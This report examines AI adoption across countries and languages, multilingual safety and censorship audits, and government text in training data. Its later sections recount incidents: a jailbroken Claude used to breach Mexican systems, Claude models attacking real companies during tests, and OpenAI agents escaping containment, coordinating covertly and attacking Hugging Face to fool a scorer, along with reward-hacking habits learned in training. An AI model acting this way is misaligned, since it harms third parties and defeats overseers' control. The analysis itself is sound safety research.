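Microsoft estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 use generative AI tools. The table takes these estimates from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), and from two press reports, THD's *L’IA se répand très vite, mais aggrave le clivage* (2026) and Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). The Global North and South are roughly the world's richer and poorer countries.

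| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| January to March 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| April to June 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

The gap is widening, but most new users live in the South. The world averages imply that the South has about 80% of the working-age population, so it accounted for roughly two-thirds of the rise in the world average from 16.3% to 18.8%.

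OpenAI describes the gap between countries in ChatGPT use as closing. Its *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed furthest in the ranking of countries by ChatGPT messages per person between the first and second quarters of 2026. But a country can climb a ranking while falling further behind the countries at the top. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) finds that Claude use is becoming more concentrated, with the top 20 countries' share of per-person use rising from 45% to 48%.

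Income explains some of this, though perhaps less than Anthropic suggests. Its January report linked a 1% rise in GDP per person to a 0.7% rise in Claude use per person. Strauss (2026) reanalysed the data in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* and found that income does not explain use well among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives.

The highest rates are in small, rich countries. In the second quarter of 2026, 73.3% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used the tools, and 64.3% in Singapore. The United States had reached 31.3% a quarter earlier. India has many more users, with 100 million of the roughly 800 million people who use ChatGPT each week, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market*.

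Twelve of the fifteen economies where use grew fastest between June 2025 and March 2026 were in Asia. Microsoft attributes this partly to models' better command of Asian languages. THD reports that on MMMLU, a test that puts the same knowledge questions in 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, the gap with English fell from about ten points in 2024 to less than one. Cheaper plans and the spread of smartphones may have contributed as much to the growth. But if better ability does attract users, a language's speakers will start using models soon after the models become competent in it. According to Wei and colleagues, a language is most dangerous at that stage, because models do not yet reliably refuse harmful requests in it.

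### Whether later users differ from earlier ones

Later users seem to want different things from earlier ones. People in the Global North mostly look for information and recommendations, while people in the Global South more often want to learn and gain new skills. Anthropic (2026) likewise found that people in the poorest countries use Claude for coursework more than people in richer ones do. Someone still learning a subject is probably less likely to notice a wrong answer than a professional using the model to save time.

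Users' ages also vary. People aged 18 to 24 send the largest share of ChatGPT messages in India, according to OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT*. But in almost every country, people over 35 are sending a growing share, which rose by more than ten percentage points in a year in France and Czechia.

The mix of requests would change even without new users. Six months after joining, ChatGPT users send 50% more messages a day than at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of task. Anthropic describes a similar pattern across users, with early adopters favouring coding and later ones also asking about sports, products and home repairs.

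Differences in how much model reasoning people use may affect safety more directly. OpenAI's *Ending the capability overhang* reports that leading countries use three times as much of the models' reasoning per person as lagging ones. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Grok gave harmful answers more often without a reasoning step, so users in lagging countries may more often get the less safe version of a model. Alternatively, they may use less reasoning just because they ask simpler questions.

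These data are good evidence that the population of users is changing, but they don't measure how often the answers were harmful. The change is a reason to measure failure rates again, since growth alone can make a rare failure happen daily. OpenAI's figures also exclude users under 18 and accounts that organisations manage, so they would not cover a bank's or a public office's assistant.

### Persian and English answers about a war

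The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, compared four chatbots in English and Persian between 9 and 30 March 2026, just after war broke out between the United States and Iran. The chatbots used GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1. ADL researchers wrote eight questions about the war and antisemitism, some based on conspiracy theories, and asked each question ten times in each language. They published the results in *Lost in Translation*, which is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name.

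All four chatbots were less likely to identify and reject antisemitism when answering in Persian. Asked in English whether Donald Trump was a puppet of the Jews, Grok replied that no credible evidence supported the claim and that it echoed antisemitic conspiracy theories. One of its Persian answers said only that he was not a puppet "in the strictest sense".

The Persian answers were also shorter and less current. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in English and none in Persian, and some of Gemini's Persian answers described the war as a future possibility. The ADL argues that a model able to explain something in English almost certainly has the knowledge to explain it in Persian. That fits what Piratla and colleagues found for older facts, but it can't be true of the war, which began on 28 February, too late to be in the models' training data. The English answers about the war must have come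 from web searches, so the chatbots probably searched less often in Persian or found less when they did. More safety training in Persian would not fix that. More searching would help only if the sources were good, and Grok cited one account belonging to a Star Trek fan and another that seemed to impersonate Iran's Ayatollah.

For its audit, the ADL had Gemini 3.1 Pro translate the Persian answers into English, and a native speaker checked only 20 responses. Much of the finding depends on phrases such as "in the strictest sense", which a translator can easily strengthen or soften. The ADL reports themes and examples but no failure rate for either language. It also gives the total as 800 responses, but eight questions asked ten times each of four chatbots in two languages make 640.

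The ADL's purpose is to expose antisemitism, and it says it used a Western framework to identify it. This matters more for some of the judgements than for others. One question contained a derogatory adjective that is common in everyday Persian, and people may reasonably disagree about how much a chatbot should comment on it, though they are unlikely to dispute whether the war had started. None of the questions asked for dangerous help, so the audit does not measure how often the chatbots refuse harmful requests in Persian.

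### Criticising governments in ten countries

Answers can also vary with the country a user asks about, even when the language stays the same. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI with requests in English. The requests covered five countries that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each, they concerned a named leader, a public office, an institution and the government as a whole. Seven types of request, each repeated five times, would have produced 14,000 responses, but technical faults reduced the total to 13,524.

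Two of the seven types were requests for political criticism, as a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. The models refused 14% of these requests about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones.

The Board wrote its requests in English, partly to keep differences in language ability out of the comparison, and sent them all from an internet address in Australia. The gap therefore concerns the country under discussion, not the user's language or location, and the result doesn't show what a Thai speaker in Bangkok would get. It also doesn't show what people see in an app, because the researchers reached the models through cloud services and switched off the services' extra filters.

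The Board could not establish the cause. Developers may have restricted some topics on purpose, or the models may have learned the caution from their training text. The models' own explanations don't show which, because some cited a general policy against criticising leaders by name, yet the same models wrote the same flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. Lack of knowledge could also explain part of the gap, since the Board counted a limerick with no criticism in it as a refusal, and a model with little information about Cambodian politics may produce a bland one. The Board compared only five clear cases in each group of countries, so the averages may not hold for the many countries in between.

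The models refused to give opinions about equally often for both groups. When they answered, they were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, often because of the danger to the protester. That advice is sensible in Riyadh but mostly irrelevant in Brisbane. Because the request reads the same in both cases, the model needs the user's location, much as the bank's assistant needs the public office's rule.

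Meta funds the Oversight Board to review the company's content decisions, as The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* notes, and the study tested one of Meta's models. The Board may also gain from finding such a problem. It has suggested that AI companies could benefit from its expertise, though none has publicly shown interest, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. The Associated Press asked several of the companies about the study and got no immediate replies, as PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* reports.

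### Government text in the training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) traces one way a government can affect a model it neither owns nor regulates. The paper combines six studies, five of them about China.

The researchers took 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches official ideology, then searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training collection that draws on Common Crawl's archive. Long passages matched in 1.64% of the documents, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other sites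 had copied the text. Blocking those known sites would therefore have left nearly nine-tenths of the matching documents in the collection.

Commercial models had apparently been trained on this text too. They completed distinctive phrases from it 3% to 10% of the time when given the first ten words.

To test the effect on answers, Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on more Chinese text. After training on 6,400 government-scripted articles, almost 80% of its Chinese answers about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a smaller effect, so the scripted wording itself seems to matter. The effect was strongest in Chinese, followed by languages with similar writing, such as Japanese. It is probably smaller in ordinary training, because this model had seen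 little Chinese before and was trained on the scripted articles last.

Answers from commercial models are consistent with this. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question about China, one prompted in Chinese and one in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For questions about other subjects, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt about half the time. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports a milder example. ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but said in Chinese that it depends on the definition.

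The sixth study covered 37 countries where at least 70% of a language's speakers live. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable to its government the models' answers were in its own language compared with English. Messing (2026), a co-author of the study, repeated the comparison in 38 countries with current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers. The pattern therefore persists in current models, although developers have retired most of those in the original study. Countries with little press freedom also differ from others in many other ways, so press freedom may not be the cause. Language models also rated which answers were more favourable, and those ratings may be less reliable in Turkmen than in Danish.

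An outside actor could exploit the same route without access to the model. If somebody published enough free text with a consistent message, other sites might copy it, a web archive might collect it, and a developer might train on it. The model would then repeat the message in its own words, with no sign of its source. Waight and colleagues compare this to *data poisoning*, in which an attacker plants material in training data to change a model's behaviour. They expect the influence to be strongest where an institution produces a lot of text, phrases it consistently, and uses a language that has little other text and few speakers elsewhere. A million added pages would be about 1% of the training text in a language that already had 100 million pages, but a third in a language that had two million.

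Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports no evidence that any government had deliberately tried to influence models, but predicts that governments will try in future if they are not already doing so. Influencing models would be much harder for a private group than for a state with its own newspapers, at least in a language as large as Chinese. The paper did not test how little text would be enough, or whether planted text can weaken refusals. Useful text can reach models by the same route. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health bodies also influence models' answers.

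### What developers have done and promised

The ADL tested finished products, and the Oversight Board tested models with the extra filters off. Neither ran both tests, so neither could tell whether a fault was in the model or in the software around it. Developers can run both tests on their own systems, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends in its July 2026 brief.

If a developer's *system card*, the report that accompanies a new model, gives only an average safety score for all languages, it can hide a serious weakness in one of them. The Forum wants developers to report results separately by language, dialect or script, type of harm and method of attack, and to state how much the raters disagreed.

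Nobody can test thousands of languages in depth, so the Forum suggests dividing them into three tiers. Languages in the first tier would get full evaluations. They would be chosen by number of speakers, the presence of likely attackers, available data, and variety of script and language family. The second tier would get basic evaluations, and the third, for low-resource languages, would get a minimum safety standard and some targeted research. The Forum wants jailbreak tests to cover more languages, because attackers can use languages that few ordinary customers use.

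That exception matters because the languages where models have tended to be weakest otherwise get the least attention under the tiers. The tiers would also need regular revision, since a developer's 2023 list based on its users would have undercounted Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese.

Tests on weapons and advanced cyberattacks are especially hard to extend to new languages. They require native speakers who are also experts in the subject, and the Forum describes such people as scarce. Every translator or annotation service that sees the questions could leak them, and export controls may restrict who can read them. Translating an old English test is easier, but the English version may already be in the training data, which would inflate the model's score in the new language.

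Some of the work already exists, and some is only planned.

| Initiative | Done | Planned or recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's red-teaming challenge | Over 350 people in nine Asian countries tested models for stereotypes in regional languages | |
| Public institutes' joint exercise | Tests in ten languages | |
| AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons | Tests of 12 types of harm in English, French and Chinese | Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese |
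| New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments | Signed in February 2026 | Stronger multilingual abilities, and evaluations for under-represented languages and cultures |
| Frontier Model Forum's brief | Published in July 2026 | Three tiers, separate tests of model and product, results by language |

*Red-teaming* means attacking a system to find its faults. In Singapore's red-teaming challenge, participants got models to produce more than 1,000 stereotypes, including some about local groups that a translated English test would probably have missed. This count is not a failure rate, because it excludes attempts that produced no stereotype. The challenge also tested only for bias, so it does not show how the models handle requests about weapons or cyberattacks in the same languages.

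The New Delhi signatories recognised the need for better evaluations and better language ability, and the order in which developers meet these needs matters. Better evaluations could reveal a weakness before many people depend on the model. Better language ability attracts users and makes harmful answers more useful to an attacker. MMMLU scores in 14 languages have nearly caught up with those in English, while the Forum still describes safety training outside English as rare.

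## Attacks and accidents in real systems

Researchers can send a model the same request in two languages and compare the answers. A real attack or accident usually happens in only one setting, so nobody sees what the model would have done in another. If an attacker writing in Spanish succeeds, the reason may be the language, the attacker's persistence, a weakness the model has in every language, or a connection that an engineer left open.

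### How to tell whether the setting was to blame

Let p_new be the chance of a failure in the new setting, and p_old the chance in a familiar one with the same model, the same safeguards and the same effort by the attacker. If the new setting can only add failures, the share of failures there that would not have happened in the familiar setting is

(p_new − p_old) / p_new.

Suppose a single attempt at a harmful request succeeds 1% of the time in English and 3% of the time in Swahili.

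| Attempts | At least one success, English | At least one success, Swahili | Share of Swahili successes due to the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 26% | 60% | 57% |
| 300 | 95% | almost 100% | 5% |

The weakness in Swahili is the same in every row, but an attacker who tries 300 times would almost always succeed in English too. The attacker still needs fewer attempts in Swahili, where the first success takes 33 on average, compared with 100 in English.

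After an incident, investigators can estimate p_old by replaying the recorded conversation or task many times with only the setting changed. Without a replay, the record can still help rule out some explanations. If the model objected to the request in the new language, it had probably recognised the danger. If similar attacks also succeed in familiar settings, the new setting is a less likely cause.

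### The breaches in Mexico

Between December 2025 and February 2026, somebody used AI models to break into Mexican government systems, according to the Israeli start-up Gambit Security. Its researchers found records of the attack publicly available online, including long conversations with Claude. According to Gambit's first account, from February, described in Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the attacker wrote to Claude in Spanish and took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so that figure must include duplicates, companies or people who have died.

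In April, Gambit published a longer report that raised its count of agencies to nine and extended the campaign, previously put at about a month, to mid-February. TechRadar describes a single attacker, while Live Science describes a small group.

Several of the organisations involved dispute parts of this account. Claims Journal reported most of the replies below, and SC Media reported the tax authority's.

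| Subject | Gambit's account | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | The attacker broke in | Dismissed the reported breach |
| National electoral institute | The attacker broke in | Had found no unauthorised access in recent months |
| State of Jalisco | The attacker broke in | Only federal networks were affected |
| Claude | Objected at first, then ran thousands of commands on government networks | Anthropic confirmed a jailbreak and banned the accounts |
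| ChatGPT | Advised the attacker when Claude got stuck | OpenAI said its tools refused, and banned the accounts |

Mexican officials had said in December that they were investigating breaches at several public institutions, but it is unclear whether they meant this attack. Gambit released its first findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a commercial reason to want attention. Anthropic's reply still leaves little doubt that the attacker misused Claude, but the extent of the theft is less certain. Gambit and OpenAI could both be right if OpenAI meant the requests it had flagged and Gambit counted others that looked harmless on their own.

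The record gives little reason to think that the attack succeeded because it was in Spanish. The attacker claimed to have permission to test the systems, but Claude recognised a warning sign and objected when the instructions included hiding the evidence, which an honest tester has no need to do. The attacker got past the objection by changing approach, though Claude went on refusing some requests. An Anthropic representative said the attacker had probed Claude continuously until a jailbreak worked. An attacker that persistent might have succeeded in English too, even if Claude were easier to jailbreak in Spanish. Spanish is also a high-resource language, and even the small model that Balani and Panda tested recognised harm almost as well in Spanish as in English.

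The attacker's claim of permission probably mattered more than the language. Security firms do test government systems under contract, and a contractor might send Claude a similar request. Even perfect Spanish would not reveal whether this user had such a contract. Claude lacked information about the institution, just as the public office's assistant lacks information about who may approve a payment. Anthropic could check the role of language by replaying the conversations in English and Spanish and comparing how often Claude complies.

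### Attackers who speak other languages

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers' use of Claude in operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One espionage campaign, which had a Russian-speaking operator, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. A French speaker ran a separate theft operation. Anthropic credits the attackers' gains to speed and automation rather than to any weakness in Claude's handling of Russian or French. An operator's own language also doesn't show which language they used with Claude.

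These cases do show how well models' skills carry over to unfamiliar software. Anthropic's investigators say AI makes obscure system configurations easy to understand and exploit, so rarity no longer protects a system. The espionage group broke into a North African government's technology authority and took more than 300,000 national identity records. The ministry with its own records system therefore can't assume that the system will confuse attackers as much as it might confuse the ministry's assistant. The claim about rarity is Anthropic's judgement. It doesn't rest on a comparison of common and rare systems, and it covers only attackers Anthropic caught.

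Banning accounts may interrupt an attacker without stopping them. Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, discusses the Mexican case alongside activity from June 2026, in which attackers again used several models to solve technical problems.

None of the attacks described here depended on a low-resource language, but this is weak evidence about how common such attacks are, since published cases could easily omit them. If 5% of campaigns used a low-resource language, and developers detected a tenth of those but half of all others, only about 1% of detected campaigns would involve such a language. A collection of 20 detected campaigns would then have an 81% chance of containing none. Attackers have a reason to look for the weakest setting, but a determined attacker who can already succeed in English or Spanish may not need to.

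### Security tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 security tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. The tests asked Claude to find secret information on another machine in a fictional network. The instructions said it had no internet access, but it did, because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the setup.

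| Model | Tests | What it did | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Broke into a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognised in all four tests that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated |
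| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Mythos 5 is the clearest example of a model mistaking reality for an exercise. Early in the test, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates, and partly because the machines' date was in 2026. The authorities and the date were both genuine. A model's training text ends some time before people use the model, so it can mistake the current year for an error. If that happened here, Mythos 5 treated a difference between the world and its training data as proof of a test. Every model in use encounters such differences, and they would be more common in a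 ministry's unfamiliar software.

The problem seems different in the four Opus 4.7 tests, where the model worked out that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Anthropic says Opus took the company to be part of the challenge, but describes such reasoning in only two of the tests. A mistaken belief about what was real therefore explains the other two less well. They look more like the refusal failures in low-resource languages, where models could detect harm internally and still comply.

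Six tests out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but most tests probably never brought Claude into contact with a real system. The rate of attacks among those that did could be far higher. The internal model was the newest of the three and the only one to stop. Newer models may behave better, but each model faced a different scenario, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases.

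In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, still attributes the incidents to poor operational security but adds two faults in the models. One is motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets new evidence so that it can keep an earlier belief. The other is a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic is now rerunning the models with specific changes to the environment, which is the kind of replay needed to estimate p_old.

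This behaviour can also occur without a misconfigured network. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. The normal safeguards against cyberattacks were off in all these tests, as they usually are when researchers measure what a model can do. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour found in its July review, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often customers' products would do the same.

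Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write limits as instructions instead of descriptions. A model that has read "You do not have internet access" and then reaches a website can conclude that the website is fake. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if the model finds that it has access. The same advice would help the public office if it tested its assistant on what staff believed was a copy of the payment system. An instruction not to send payments would still apply if the system turned out to be the live one.

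### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string to prove it succeeded. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without direct access to the internet.

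The agents had access to an internal store of software packages, and some found they could leave each other messages there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that joined this improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They also found previously unknown flaws in the package store, which gave them internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

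Early accounts said the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they may not have considered this cheating. OpenAI's August report also says they were trying to find solutions online. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, came to a different conclusion after reading the agents' reasoning. Many agents were already confident that their task had no solution. Within hours, they had also found a way to work out the hidden strings without attacking the program.

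The agents expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject any string obtained the wrong way, so they did not rely on this shortcut. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted the strings and received full marks.

The conflict is partly one of emphasis, because agents did ask for material about their tasks before the attack began. METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. METR's account better explains why agents that already had the strings continued, and it counts against the idea that they mistook Hugging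 Face for part of the exercise.

METR's evidence has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records to examine, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although that model also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR says it caught the model making errors and describing the agents too charitably, and could not rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. It gave METR free use of its models but did not pay for the work.

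### Training habits and failed containment

The agents had practised much of this behaviour during training. OpenAI searched old training records and found agents that had been rewarded for getting round their limits. One agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing it broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. Another had to set the time on a post through a page that offered no way to do so, so it took control of the machine and changed the time there. Attempts to probe the surrounding system became more common over one of the runs used to train the main model in the attack.

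Tasks without a solution seem to have triggered these habits. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved in OpenAI's own trials. Tasks from this group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Unsolved tasks may also be harder in other ways, so this does not prove that impossibility was the cause. But agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the board, which is consistent with agents trying the intended method first and turning to others when it fails.

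An experiment by Anthropic gives stronger evidence that training can produce such behaviour. Researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations based partly on the Hugging Face attack, the model then tried to escape its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models went nearly as far. The comparison isolates the effect of the training well, but another language model simulated all the systems under attack, and ordinary training would contain a much smaller share of environments that allow cheating. In the spring, Anthropic flagged just over 10% of its production environments for faults that included broken tasks as well as opportunities to cheat.

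Models can also carry such habits into tasks where they make no sense. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one, though some of its other training tasks did have a reviewer. The company discarded three days of training to remove the habit. OpenAI's agents, which tried very hard to deceive a scorer that did not exist, may also have carried over a habit, although METR traces their belief in the scorer to a research paper about the test.

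Errors in containment allowed these habits to cause damage. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. OpenAI's staff linked the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that it could continue. On 5 July, after the package store had crashed, they found that agents had taken control of it. They removed that version, fixed the flaws they knew about and allowed testing to resume on 7 July. By the next day, agents had built a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

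Neither explanation is enough alone, because agents without the habit might have ignored the flaws in the package store, and agents with it could not have reached Hugging Face through a sealed network. The number of agents made both problems worse. If each of 20,000 agents independently had a one in 10,000 chance of trying to escape and succeeding, the chance that at least one got out would be 86%. Making attempts either 100 times rarer or 100 times less likely to succeed would cut this to 2%. The agents also shared what they found, so a single success could help hundreds of others.

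OpenAI's later trials suggest that instructions can have an effect of about that size. In a new test, the agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. This is the closest published comparison to a replay, but it changed the safeguards rather than the setting, so it doesn't show how much unfamiliar surroundings contributed to the attack.

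OpenAI partly blames unfamiliar surroundings. It trains agents to cooperate through an official tool, and says in its report that the improvised message board took them outside their training conditions. But the report also states that agents had occasionally used improvised channels during training and that rewards had reinforced the practice, which weakens this explanation. In May, two months before the attack, agents in training were already leaving each other notes in the same package store. Agents had also targeted Hugging Face that month. On 13 May, one used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a file, and on 26 May others used such credentials to set up a relay to the web on the platform. The break-in to Hugging Face's own systems and the scale of the cooperation were new in July, but both built on what agents had done in May.
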